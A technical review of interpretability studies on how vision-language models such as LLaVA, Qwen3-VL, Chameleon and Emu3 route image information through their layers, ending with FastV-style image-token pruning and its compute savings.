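The image tokens also become easier to decode into words as they pass through the backbone. In the best layer, about three quarters of the way through, the logit lens decoded an average of 23.7% of the positions on a large object as the object's name. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was only 6.5%, and the best layer was somewhat deeper.

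Most of this content seems to be present before the backbone processes the image. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, used the logit lens to check whether patches on an animal's ear or tail could be read as "ear" or "tail", and blocked attention between those patches and the rest of the image. Blocking it in the backbone alone made little difference. When they blocked it in the encoder alone, the backbone made up for most of the loss. Blocking it in both made the parts much harder to identify. In normal use, then, this content is available to the text positions from the backbone's first layers.

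To test whether the last position takes information directly from the object's tokens, the October study blocked its attention to those tokens and their neighbours in windows of about ten layers. On the 100 open questions, performance fell by 18% when layers 15 to 24 were blocked, by 10% for layers 11 to 20 and by 1% or less for the early windows. Blocking the last position's attention to all the other image tokens reduced performance by 12% in layers 1 to 10 and by at most 4% elsewhere. The study also tested whether late image tokens hold a summary of the image by stopping the last row of image tokens from attending to the rows above it. This had no effect at any depth. LLaVA-Phi showed much the same pattern. The study concluded that the last position extracts information about the object directly from the object's tokens in the middle to late layers.

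The small size of the effect is a problem for this conclusion. The model kept 67% of its performance even when the last position could not attend to the object's tokens or their neighbours in any layer, whereas replacing those same tokens had ruined its answers to 87% of the open questions. Much of the information about the object must therefore have reached the last position through other positions. It does not appear to have gone through the last row of image tokens. The question's text positions are an obvious candidate, but the study never blocked them from attending to the image.

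### Two transfers into the question

Zhang and colleagues blocked that connection. They used 5,525 questions of six types from GQA, a set of questions about real-world photographs. Three types offer two options, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal. The other three ask what two objects have in common, whether certain objects are present, and where in the image something is. LLaVA-1.5-13B scores above 80% on all six types. Zhang and colleagues analyzed each model only on the questions it answered correctly. Their main results come from blocking the connection in windows of nine layers in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

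Their first experiment cut connections into the last position. Blocking its attention to the question lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to about 30% on questions about an object's attribute, with the largest drops in the middle layers. Blocking its attention to the image changed almost nothing, with a slight drop only on questions about an object's location. Blocking its attention to itself made no difference, so the answer was not already at that position.

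The second experiment stopped the question's positions from attending to the image, which lowered the probability of the correct answer in two separate ranges of layers. Blocking around layers 0 to 4 lowered it by about 60% on average. Blocking around layer 10 lowered it by about 21% for four of the six question types, and by less for comparisons and questions about presence.

A third experiment explained the two drops. Zhang and colleagues divided the image tokens into those that overlap the objects named in the question and all the others. Cutting the question off from the other tokens accounted for most of the first drop, and cutting it off from the named objects accounted for most of the second. The result was the same when they excluded the roughly three tokens per image that have unusually large vectors, which may hold global information.

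The original form of the transfer claim is therefore a sequence:

1. In the lowest layers, general information from the whole image moves into the question's positions.
2. Somewhat later, information about the objects that matter for the question moves into the same positions.
3. In the middle layers, the merged result moves from the question's positions to the last position.

Logit lens results fit this order. At the last position, the probability of the correct word rises from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle of the network, while step 3 is still under way.

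"Mid-layer transfer" is a loose name for this sequence, because the larger of the two transfers out of the image happens almost at the start of the backbone and the second happens around layer 10 of 40, a normalised depth of only 0.25. The abstract adds to the confusion by placing the second transfer in the middle layers and the last step in the higher ones. Anyone testing the claim on a new model should predict the measured depths, and should remember that a nine-layer window around layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14. Zhang and colleagues tried windows from 1 to 15 layers. The two drops appeared at every window size but gradually merged as the window grew, so a wide window could hide one of the two steps.

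More selective blocking shows that the route depends on how the question is worded. In questions about attributes and categories, the second transfer brings much more visual information to the correct option than to the wrong one, and the last position then reads mainly from the options. Blocking the last position from reading the wrong option even raises the probability of the right answer. In questions about spatial relations, such as whether the door is to the right or to the left of the bed, the options are in the middle of the sentence, and most of the visual information goes to other words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that options in the middle cannot collect the whole question because a position has access only to what comes before it.

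They also replaced the image with a detailed written description and gave it to the language model that LLaVA-1.5-13B was built from. In the lower layers, information moved directly from the description to the last position, a flow that was almost absent for images. LLaVA models therefore process image tokens differently from a long caption.

Work from the same month on image descriptions also found that the prompt's text positions held a high-level description of the image, both in a model with 76 billion parameters and in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The middle layers were critical. A context 20 times smaller than the full one preserved 96% of the performance on visual question answering. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, take this work as evidence that image information reaches the output through the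 language context.

### Where the two studies disagree

The two studies overlap on only part of one connection, the one from the image to the last position.

| Blocked connection | Zhang and colleagues: fall in probability of the correct answer | *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*: fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Question cannot attend to the image | About 60% in the lowest layers, about 21% around layer 10 | Not tested |
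| Last position cannot attend to the question | Up to about 30% | Not tested |
| Last position cannot attend to any image token | Close to zero, slight for questions about location | Not tested |
| Last position cannot attend to the object's tokens and their neighbours | Not tested | 18% in layers 15 to 24, 33% in all layers |
| Last position cannot attend to the other image tokens | Not tested | 12% in layers 1 to 10, 18% in all layers |

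The third and fourth rows conflict. Zhang and colleagues blocked more of the image and found less damage, so the number of blocked tokens cannot explain the difference. The windows were similar in length, though not as a share of the backbone. Model size is not an obvious explanation either, because Zhang and colleagues report the same flow in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model used in the October study.

The questions are a more likely cause. Half of Zhang and colleagues' question types include the correct answer as one of two options, so the model only has to pick the right one. In the October study, the experimenters used open questions and started the model's reply with "It is a", so the last position had to produce the name of an object that appeared nowhere in the text. Zhang and colleagues saw a slight direct flow only for questions about location, which also offer no options. But their questions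 about what two objects have in common offer no options either and showed no such flow, so the presence of options cannot be the whole explanation.

The two sets of results are consistent with both pathways existing and with the amount of information each carries depending on the task, an explanation Salazar and colleagues later investigated with activation patching. The October results contradict the stronger claim that the last position takes nothing important directly from the image, but they do not show that the direct pathway is the main one.

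Findings also conflict on whether the upper layers need the image tokens. Zhang and colleagues removed all image tokens from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-v1.6-13B, half of its depth, and accuracy stayed the same on six benchmarks. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, blocking attention from the last position to the object's tokens and their neighbours only in layers 21 to 31 lowered accuracy by 11%. The loss may have shown up in the second test because it used a small set of questions that all depend on naming one small object, whereas benchmark averages can hide such a loss.

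### Which heads carry the information

Both studies blocked whole layers, whereas Kim and colleagues traced the transfer to individual attention heads in ten models from four families: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL. They asked each model to name the main object in a photograph with a single word, and used 200 COCO images for which it answered correctly.

Switching off one head at a time told them little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score in 80% of cases, probably because other heads took over. So they switched off a random 75% of all heads at once, recorded the score of the correct word, and repeated this 10,000 times for each image. To switch a head off, they gave it average image content from 100 other pictures, which leaves its attention pattern more natural than a knockout does. They then fitted a linear model:

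$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^{\top}\theta + b$$

Here $x$ has one entry per head, 1 if the head is intact and 0 if it is off. $\hat{\pi}(x)$ is the predicted score of the correct word, scaled so that 0 is the score with all heads off and 1 is the score with all heads intact. Each entry of $\theta$ is the contribution of one head. The method takes a lot of compute, about 0.8 GPU hours per image for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Though it is only a simple sum, the prediction still explained 77% to 92% of the variance, depending on the model, on combinations of heads held back from the fitting.

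The important heads generally lie in the middle to late layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, rewording the request or replacing photographs with sketches or clip art barely changed which heads mattered. The models also have spare capacity, since restoring 80% of the score takes far fewer heads than removing 80% of it, and the gap widens in larger models. A head's contribution showed no clear relation to how strongly it attended to the image. In the LLaVA models, many early heads attend strongly to the image but contribute almost nothing.

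This last finding is hard to reconcile with the 60% drop that Zhang and colleagues measured in the lowest layers. The tasks differ, and Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller first drop in LLaVA-1.5-7B than in the 13B model. The method may also contribute, because a knockout redistributes attention, which can itself disturb the computation. Repeating the early-layer experiment with average image content instead of a knockout would test this.

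Kim and colleagues next asked which text positions receive the image information. In their prompt, the question is followed by "ASSISTANT:" and then the model's answer. Visual information went to the tokens that make up "ASSISTANT:", and hardly any went to the question. When only these positions could receive information from the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 98% of the score, and the ten models kept between 82% and 99%. They infer that the meaning of the question moves to these final positions first and then determines which information the positions receive from the image.

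That is a third answer to where visual information goes, and it contradicts the sequence that Zhang and colleagues found. One limit is that the request was the same for every picture and named no object, so there was nothing specific to retrieve from the image at the question's positions. Another is that the experiment kept only the smallest set of heads that restored 80% of the score. These models have so much spare capacity that heads outside that set could still carry visual information into the question. Kim and colleagues point out that blocking only the last position still lets information from the image reach it through the neighbouring positions after the question, which also complicates the October results.

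Finally, Kim and colleagues applied the same regression to image tokens, but only in the four LLaVA models. The answer depended mostly on a sparse subset of the object's tokens, and partly on a few background tokens. Many tokens that received a lot of attention were unnecessary. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention and contribution correlated at 0.70, which helps explain why methods that remove the least attended tokens can work. But they had weighted the attention by the importance of each head and text position, and raw attention maps don't include this weighting.

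### The models behind the claims

| Claim | Models | How closely related |
|---|---|---|
| Visual information enters the question's positions in two steps and then moves to the last position | LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B, Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B | One encoder and similar training data; three Vicuna backbones and one Llama 3 |
| The positions of the prompt hold a description of the image | A 76-billion-parameter model, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Very different in size |
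| The last position reads the object's tokens directly | LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-Phi | One design with two backbones |
| The encoder supplies most of the context for object parts, and the backbone can compensate | LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, BakLLaVA, TinyLLaVA | One CLIP encoder with different backbones |
| Heads in the middle to late layers carry visual information to the positions just before the answer | Four LLaVA models, four InternVL2.5 models, two Qwen2-VL models | Four families, two of them LLaVA |
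| Many highly attended image tokens are unnecessary | LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 13B | One series |

LLaVA-1.5-7B appears in every row, so the claims rest on overlapping evidence. The head study has the widest range of models, but it covers only one task, and its LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT models have similar patterns of important heads. Kim and colleagues attribute this similarity to the two families' shared backbone. If they are right, the four LLaVA models provide less evidence than four independent models would.

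Even closely related models differ in the details. In Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B, Zhang and colleagues saw one drop instead of two when they cut the question off from the image. They still count this as a two-step transfer, because the background tokens matter more in the lower layers and the object's tokens matter more in the layers that follow. The two steps came in the same order as in the related models, but a test that required two separate drops would have failed.

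## The transfer retested on other tasks, models and fusion designs

The two knockout studies of LLaVA models used different kinds of questions, which may be why they found different routes. Salazar and colleagues tested this explanation by applying the same interventions to three tasks in one model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The tasks were recognition (what an object is), localisation (where it is in the picture) and relation (where it is relative to a second object).

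For each task they drew 400 synthetic pictures of coloured shapes on a three-by-three grid. Paired pictures differ only in the property the question asks about. They also used photographs. For recognition they took COCO images and questions such as "What is the person holding?" from the October 2024 study of LLaVA. For the other two tasks they mirrored each photograph, which swaps only left and right, so their patching results on photographs don't cover above and below.

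### Two pathways in one model

The main experiment gives the image tokens and the text positions conflicting information about a shape. The model runs on a picture of a circle, but in every layer the experimenters replace the states at the question's text positions with states from a run on a picture of a star. If the model answers "star", it took the shape from the text positions, and if it answers "circle", from somewhere else, most obviously the image tokens.

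| Task | Pictures | Pairs | Answer follows the image | Answer follows the text positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 61 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Relations | Synthetic | 200 | 2% | 98% |
| Relations | Photographs | 959 | 8.6% | 91.4% |
| Localisation | Synthetic | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Localisation | Photographs | 1,770 | 10.1% | 89.9% |

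The same model therefore uses the direct pathway for recognition and the text-mediated one for relations. Patching one layer at a time shows that the answer to a relation question depends at first on the image tokens. In the middle layers it comes to depend on the text positions, and from then on replacing the image tokens no longer changes the answer. In recognition, replacing the image tokens changes the answer throughout the network, while replacing the text states never does.

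Localisation uses either pathway, depending on the pictures. Salazar and colleagues suggest this is because the model first has to find the object in question among the others in a photograph, whereas a single shape on a white background needs no search. Adding irrelevant shapes to the synthetic pictures would test this explanation.

Listing the permitted answers in the prompt also changed the route. When the recognition prompt ended with the names of four shapes, accuracy stayed at 100%, but replacing the text states in the middle layers often changed the answer. Rewording the question had much less effect. The largest shift was in synthetic relations, where the share of answers that followed the image rose from 2% to 13.5%.

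These results do much to reconcile the LLaVA studies. The October study asked open recognition questions, which favour the direct pathway, whereas Zhang and colleagues mostly offered options or asked for comparisons. However, calling a question "spatial" does not reliably indicate which route the model uses. If a question asks for the colour of the square to the left of the green one, the answer is an attribute, even though finding the square involves a relation. Salazar and colleagues note that Cui and colleagues, in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), found direct reading for such questions.

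### Why a blocked route may still be the normal one

The text positions contain the object's identity even when the model doesn't normally read it there. Salazar and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B an image of pure noise and copied in the text states from a run on the real picture. Choosing among the permitted answers, the model correctly answered all the synthetic questions, 82% of the recognition questions on photographs, and about 95% of the relation and localisation questions. Recognition rose to 92% with a black image instead of noise, so the noise probably caused part of the loss.

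They then blocked attention from the last position to the image tokens in all layers. This did not lower performance on the synthetic tasks, and on photographs the effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3.6. Patching had shown that 97% to 100% of the answers followed the image, yet this knockout alone would suggest that the direct pathway is irrelevant to recognition.

A knockout measures how hard a connection is to replace. The text positions compute their states whether or not the last position uses them, so when the image tokens become unavailable, the last position can take the answer from the text positions instead. Patching keeps both sources available and shows which one the answer follows. Backup components made up for almost all of the loss here, whereas in text-only models they typically make up for only part of it.

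Patching also has a weakness, because it creates a conflict between two sources that normally agree. It shows which source prevails in that conflict, but both might contribute when they agree.

The fallback also seems to work in the other direction. In synthetic relations, 98% of the answers followed the text positions, but blocking those positions from attending to the image lowered accuracy by only 10.5 points, to 89.5%. The model scored 25% with a black image, so some other route must have supplied the relation when those positions were blocked.

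That route may not be direct. Salazar and colleagues excluded the end-of-image marker and the chat template's role markers from all their interventions, and they acknowledge that visual information could flow through such positions. Kim and colleagues had found that in LLaVA models, visual information went mainly to the markers just before the answer. "Direct" in the patching results therefore means only that the information did not pass through the words of the question. The preferred pathways did not change when the patched group included the first words of a prefilled answer, so those words are unlikely to carry the information, but the markers could still do so.

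### LLaVA-1.5 lacks the fallback around the question

The patching results also held in the larger Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, where all recognition answers followed the image and 80% to 100% of relation answers followed the text positions. InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern as Qwen3-VL-4B. The one difference in LLaVA-1.5-7B was that it used the text positions for localisation even in synthetic pictures.

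The knockouts show a larger difference between the three models than Salazar and colleagues suggest when they summarize all three as having a similar routing structure. The table gives accuracy on the synthetic tasks for the intact model, then with the question blocked from attending to the image, and then, in brackets, without a usable image.

| Task | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3.5-4B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
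|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 100 → 100 (24.5) | 100 → 100 (26.5) | 100 → 24.5 (24.5) |
| Localisation | 100 → 100 (24.0) | 100 → 100 (23.0) | 75.8 → 26.3 (27.5) |
| Relations | 100 → 89.5 (25.0) | 100 → 63.0 (28.2) | 28.5 → 24.8 (24.8) |

When the question can't attend to the image, LLaVA-1.5 does about as badly as it does without an image, including on photographs. In all ten datasets with knockout results for the three models, its accuracy was within about four points of the no-image level. Qwen3-VL-4B stayed more than ten points above that level in every dataset, and InternVL3.5-4B did so in nine. Zhang and colleagues tested only LLaVA models, which may be one reason they found the text-mediated pathway so dominant.

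LLaVA's result on recognition is puzzling, because patching suggests that the model uses the direct pathway for this task. Perhaps the question's positions need information from the image to guide the last position to the right place, even though they don't contain the shape themselves. Or the knockout may disrupt LLaVA more generally. Letting the question attend to average image content, as Kim and colleagues did when they switched off heads, would help distinguish these explanations. LLaVA's result on synthetic relations is uninformative, since the intact model was already near chance.

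### Where in the backbone the image matters

Palacios and colleagues investigated how deep in the backbone the transfer happens in seven models: LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and 8B, InternVL2-8B, Cambrian-8B and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B. Despite its name, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 differs greatly from LLaVA-1.5. It has a different encoder and a Qwen3 backbone, and its training used more than 100 million samples.

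The researchers skipped a range of layers by copying the image tokens unchanged from the start of the range to its end and blocking text positions from attending to them in between. They averaged the scores on six benchmarks and rescaled them so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with no access to the image in any layer scores 0.

Skipping five neighbouring layers did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 in OneVision-4B. LLaVA has 32 layers, InternVL2 about 32 and OneVision 36, so these positions are 0.25, 0.38 and 0.44 as fractions of total depth. The five-layer window makes each fraction uncertain by about 0.06 either way, which is too little to account for the gap between LLaVA and OneVision. Skipping five layers at the beginning or end of the backbone had little effect, but with text-only prompts, skipping just a few early layers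 brought performance close to chance.

Even skipping the first six layers left more than 90% of the rescaled performance. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' first step, in which general image information enters the question in the lowest layers. But Zhang and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer, which can fall a long way before the answer changes, while Palacios and colleagues measured benchmark scores. The nine-layer windows that Zhang and colleagues used may also have reached into the more sensitive layers above. Either way, the early transfer seems mostly unnecessary for getting the answer right.

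A second experiment blocked attention from text to image but still let the model process the image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this was harmful at the same depth as skipping that processing. In OneVision-4B, blocking attention between layers 6 and 12 had no effect, while skipping the processing of the image tokens there was very harmful. OneVision evidently processes the image for several layers before the result has to reach the text positions. This early stage would be easy to miss in LLaVA, where processing and transfer happen together.

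The middle layers also hold the most abstract description of the picture. Palacios and colleagues asked the models to classify images into ten categories and shuffled the answer letters, so that "dog" might be A in one question and B in the next. They checked whether the most similar states at the last position came from images of the same category. On average, up to 90% of these neighbours matched, and the share peaked at layer 12 in LLaVA, 16 in InternVL2 and 20 in OneVision. In later layers it fell below 40% as the states regrouped by answer letter.

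Another test compared an image with a caption of the same image. For each of $N$ questions, the experimenters recorded the state at the last position once with the image and once with the caption in its place. They measured agreement by the information imbalance:

$$\Delta_{\text{img}\to\text{text}}=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

The question whose image-based state is closest to that of question $i$ has rank $r_i$ among the neighbours of question $i$ in the caption-based states. The measure is near 0 if both versions have the same neighbours and near 1 if they are unrelated. Instruction tuning brought the two versions much closer, mainly in layers 6 to 13 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, 8 to 13 of InternVL2 and 16 to 22 of OneVision-4B. But the location of the closest match depends on which positions are compared. For LLaVA's image tokens, the closest match to the caption was in the late layers, before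 and after tuning.

### Training only the middle layers

If a model combines image and text mainly in its middle layers, training only those layers should produce a good model. Palacios and colleagues tried this with layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and layers 8 to 25 of OneVision-4B. For comparison, they trained only the remaining layers and the vocabulary matrices at both ends of the backbone. They trained the connector in every version and the encoder in OneVision. The table gives each score as a percentage of the fully trained model's score.

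| Tasks | LLaVA, 11 middle layers | LLaVA, 21 other layers | OneVision, 18 middle layers | OneVision, 18 other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 98.2 | 92.5 | 101.2 | 98.5 |
| Open questions | 100.2 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Choosing the correct caption | 101.1 | 95.1 | 100.3 | 100.5 |
| Writing captions | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| All 20 benchmarks | 98.9 | 93.7 | 100.4 | 98.0 |

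The contrast in LLaVA is convincing, since training the 11 middle layers worked better than training the 21 outer ones in all four categories. In OneVision the overall gap is only 2.4 points, and the outer layers were ahead on writing captions and level on choosing them. Palacios and colleagues report one score per configuration, so the influence of chance is unknown. The middle layers did better on 14 of the 20 benchmarks in both models, with the largest advantage on tasks that are hard to answer without the image. This supports a modest advantage for OneVision's middle layers, but the model doesn't depend on changes to them, since it reaches 98% when only the other layers are trained.

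OneVision's training history may explain the weaker contrast. Its recipe trains all parameters on 85 million image-text pairs before instruction tuning, so the middle layers may already have learned to handle images when the experiment began, whereas LLaVA's backbone had been trained only on text.

Llama-3.2-Vision-90B was too different, and perhaps too large, for the same test, so Palacios and colleagues switched off some of its cross-attention layers instead of training it. The model reached 103.5% of its normal performance with only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 active, but 39.5% with only those outside this range. A middle range therefore matters even when image features enter through cross-attention. The experiment doesn't show whether the question or the last position picks up these features, because switching off a cross-attention layer blocks them from reaching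 either one at that layer.

### One position carries the image in Chameleon

Serra and colleagues studied two models trained from scratch on images and text, Chameleon and Emu3, and found a carrier that is neither an image patch nor a word of the question. They first fine-tuned the image-generating version of Emu3 to answer questions and write captions. They compared both models with four built on pretrained language backbones, including LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an older relative of the OneVision models above.

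They first blocked all text positions from attending to the end-of-image token. Then, in a separate test, they blocked the same positions from attending to the image tokens before it. The scores below use standard measures for question answering (VQAv2) and captioning (COCO).

| Model | Task | Intact | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
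| Chameleon-7B | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, blocking one token lowers performance more than blocking all the image tokens. The same is true of Emu3 on captions, but on questions, blocking the image tokens lowers performance more. Serra and colleagues describe the single token as dominant in both models, which is too strong for Emu3.

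LLaVA-OneVision scored zero on questions, which is suspiciously low. In the tests by Palacios and colleagues, six other models got about 40% on VQAv2 with no image, because they could guess many of the answers. The knockout seems to have disrupted the model's output as well as removing visual information, so this drop does not measure how much the image contributes.

Activation patching avoids that problem. The experimenters took the end-of-image state from a picture of one animal and inserted it into a run on a picture of another. This made the inserted animal more probable than the original in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and about 75% in Emu3, but had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision. In Chameleon and Emu3, the effect rose sharply at a normalised depth of about 0.3, which suggests that the end-of-image token by then holds most of the information the later layers use.

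Serra and colleagues link the single carrier to three features: training from scratch, a goal of generating both images and text, and a tokeniser that captures local detail more than meaning. Image generation alone doesn't produce a single carrier, because two of the comparison models, Janus and VILA-U, also generate images but spread the transfer over many image tokens. Chameleon and Emu3 were both trained from scratch and both use this kind of tokeniser, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those two features.

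Short training can also change how image information reaches the text. The experimenters fine-tuned Chameleon-7B and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while hiding the end-of-image token. When they then blocked that token, the models performed almost as well as the intact model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not remove the dependence on the token. The models therefore learn to rely on this single token during training, and their architecture does not require it.

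### Three fusion designs trained alike

None of these comparisons isolates the fusion design, since the models also differ in encoder, backbone and data. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong and colleagues, 2026) trained three designs under the same conditions.

The joined design puts the image tokens in front of the text, as LLaVA does. The gated cross-attention design adds a block to every backbone layer that lets text positions read the image features. With $h$ for the text states and $Z_\ell$ for the image features converted for layer $\ell$, the first part of this block computes

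$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha_\ell)\,\mathrm{CrossAttention}(h, Z_\ell)$$

The learned number $\alpha_\ell$ starts at 0, so the image initially has no influence. The third design, key-value injection, needs no new attention block. It supplies the image features to the backbone's existing attention as additional keys and values:

$$h' = \mathrm{Attention}\big(h,\,[Z_\ell; h],\,[Z_\ell; h]\big)$$

The three arguments are the queries, keys and values. Text positions can attend to the image features, but the image features have no queries. So in both layer-wise designs, image patches cannot exchange information inside the backbone or carry results from one layer to the next. Information from different patches can be combined only in the encoder or at the text positions.

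All three designs used the same SigLIP2 encoder, number of image features, data and training settings. The researchers repeated the comparison with five backbones: Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion. They first trained the connectors, and the new cross-attention blocks in designs that had them, on 558,000 image-text pairs. Then they trained the entire model on about 700,000 instruction examples, or 1.6 million for two of the Qwen models.

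The designs were not matched on parameters or computation. The layer-wise designs have more parameters because each layer has its own connector, and gated cross-attention adds still more. The joined design uses more computation because every image token passes through every layer. Suharitdamrong and colleagues acknowledge that with equal computation the layer-wise models could train for longer and might close part of the gap.

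The joined design scored highest overall, key-value injection was close behind, and gated cross-attention was far lower. The order was the same across backbones and datasets. The gap was widest on reading text in images and on video. Llama-3.2-Vision also uses cross-attention, but its developers kept the backbone frozen and trained the model at a much larger scale, so the poor result for gated cross-attention may not apply to it.

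Suharitdamrong and colleagues used the smallest Qwen backbone for most of the internal measurements. They found that image representations changed smoothly from layer to layer in the joined design but erratically in the two layer-wise designs. This difference is largely a result of how the designs are built, because each layer in the layer-wise designs gets its own conversion of the encoder's output.

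The image and text representations also merged in the last layers of the joined design but stayed apart in the others. The evidence is a three-dimensional projection of the states, which can hide differences, but Serra and colleagues found a similar late convergence in LLaVA-OneVision. They did not find it in Chameleon, which also uses a single sequence, so joining the image to the text is not enough to make their representations merge.

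The joined design performed better than key-value injection, although attention from generated words was split between image and text in much the same way in both. Attention to the image was mainly in the early layers on general questions, and ran through the middle and deep layers on questions that required reading text. Attention was therefore a poor guide to performance, and the experimenters attribute the difference to what the image representations contained.

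To examine that content, the experimenters arranged the representations in the order of the image patches and applied a Fourier transform. This separates gradual changes across the picture (low frequencies) from abrupt changes between neighbouring patches (high frequencies). The joined design retained more of the high frequencies, especially for documents and charts. The experimenters then filtered out the highest frequencies in one quarter of the backbone at a time. Accuracy fell most in the joined design, especially for charts and text in images when they filtered the two middle quarters. It fell much less with key-value injection and hardly changed with gated cross-attention.

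This is causal evidence that the joined design uses fine detail held in its image tokens. It is weaker evidence about what explains the gap between the designs, because the filter removes more from a model that has more high-frequency content, so the interventions were not equally large. Suharitdamrong and colleagues also report no control that removes the same amount of other content. However, the small effect on general questions is evidence against a general disruption.

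They did not use knockout or patching to test the transfer into the question's positions, though their models would suit such a test well. If text positions are the only place in a layer-wise backbone where visual information can accumulate, these models should use the text-mediated pathway for more tasks than the joined design does, perhaps even for recognition.

### A common middle range, with different carriers

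| Model | Depth at which the image matters most | Where the visual information is read from |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Around 0.25 | Question's positions for relations and localisation; conflicting evidence for recognition |
| InternVL2-8B | Around 0.38 | Not tested; in InternVL3.5-4B it depends on the task |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | Around 0.44 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Middle layers for relations, no single figure | Question's positions for relations, image tokens for recognition |
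| Chameleon and Emu3 | End-of-image state takes effect from about 0.3 | Mainly the end-of-image token; less clearly so in Emu3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | Cross-attention layers between 10 and 65 | Not tested |

Interventions on the image do the most damage in a range between the first layers and the later part of the backbone. This pattern recurs with several encoders and backbones and in more than one fusion design, and the evidence for it is causal. But the range is broad, and its position differs enough between models that a layer chosen for LLaVA-1.5 could be too early for OneVision, which is still processing the image at that depth.

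The route and the carrier vary more. They can change with the task, the presence of answer options and even a short round of fine-tuning, so a finding about either should be reported with the task and prompt used. LLaVA-1.5-7B is the only model that both Palacios and colleagues and Salazar and colleagues tested, and its knockout results differ sharply from those of Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-4B. A test on a new model should therefore separately patch the image tokens, the end-of-image marker, the question words and the template markers before the answer, using at least one recognition task and one relation task.

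## How many image tokens a model can do without

Image tokens usually make up most of a vision-language model's input, and every layer of the backbone spends computation on each of them. If the later layers hardly use the image, much of that computation is wasted. Token pruning removes some of the image tokens while the model runs. Work on pruning has produced three claims:

- Image tokens are redundant, so a model can lose many of them and still answer well.
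- Attention shows which ones it can lose.
- After a certain layer, it needs none of them.

Papers often treat these claims as one, but each needs its own evidence. If image tokens are very redundant, a random selection may work almost as well as a careful one. In that case, a pruned model's high score is not evidence that attention selected the right tokens. A model may also work with only a tenth of its image tokens but need that tenth through the last layer.

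### FastV and the cost of image tokens

*An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced FastV, which became a standard baseline for later pruning methods. Chen and colleagues examined the attention maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B as it responded to 1,000 image-text pairs. From the third layer on, 85% of the attention went to the system prompt, the fixed instructions at the start of the input, and the average token in that prompt received 472 times as much attention as the average image token. They concluded that the model could do without many image tokens from that layer on.

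FastV needs no retraining and works as follows:

1. Run the first $K$ layers, usually two, on the full sequence.
2. Rank the image tokens by the attention they receive.
3. Remove the lowest-ranked share $R$, usually half.
4. Run the remaining layers on the shorter sequence.

To estimate the saving, Chen and colleagues count the operations in one layer with $n$ tokens, hidden states of width $d$ and a feed-forward block of inner width $m$:

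$$C(n) = 4nd^2 + 2n^2d + 2ndm$$

The first term covers the projections into and out of the attention block, the second the attention between tokens, and the third the feed-forward block. With $T$ layers and $\hat n = (1-R)\,n$ tokens left after layer $K$, the saving is

$$1-\frac{K\,C(n)+(T-K)\,C(\hat n)}{T\,C(n)}$$

The backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B has $d = 4096$, $m = 11008$ and $T = 32$. One layer costs about 93.3 billion operations with 576 image tokens and 46.0 billion with 288. Removing half of them after layer 2 therefore saves

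$$1-\frac{2\times 93.3+30\times 46.0}{32\times 93.3}\approx 0.48$$

The paper reports 45%. Its totals match the formula for 612 tokens, so they apparently include about 36 text positions, which FastV keeps.

The compute needed for attention between tokens grows with the square of the sequence length, but at 576 tokens it is only 3% of the total. Pruning therefore saves compute almost in proportion to the number of tokens removed. With 10,496 image tokens, the most that InternVL 1.5 can produce, attention between tokens would take about 35% of the compute in a backbone of the same size, and pruning would save more.

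The original results for LLaVA-1.5-7B cover two captioning tests and two question-answering tests, with all removal after layer 2.

| Image tokens removed | Nocaps (captions) | Flickr30k (captions) | A-OKVQA (questions) | MMMU (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 34.8 |
| 50% | 99.7 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 34.4 |
| 75% | 94.6 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 34.8 |
| 90% | 72.1 | 43.7 | 70.1 | 35.0 |

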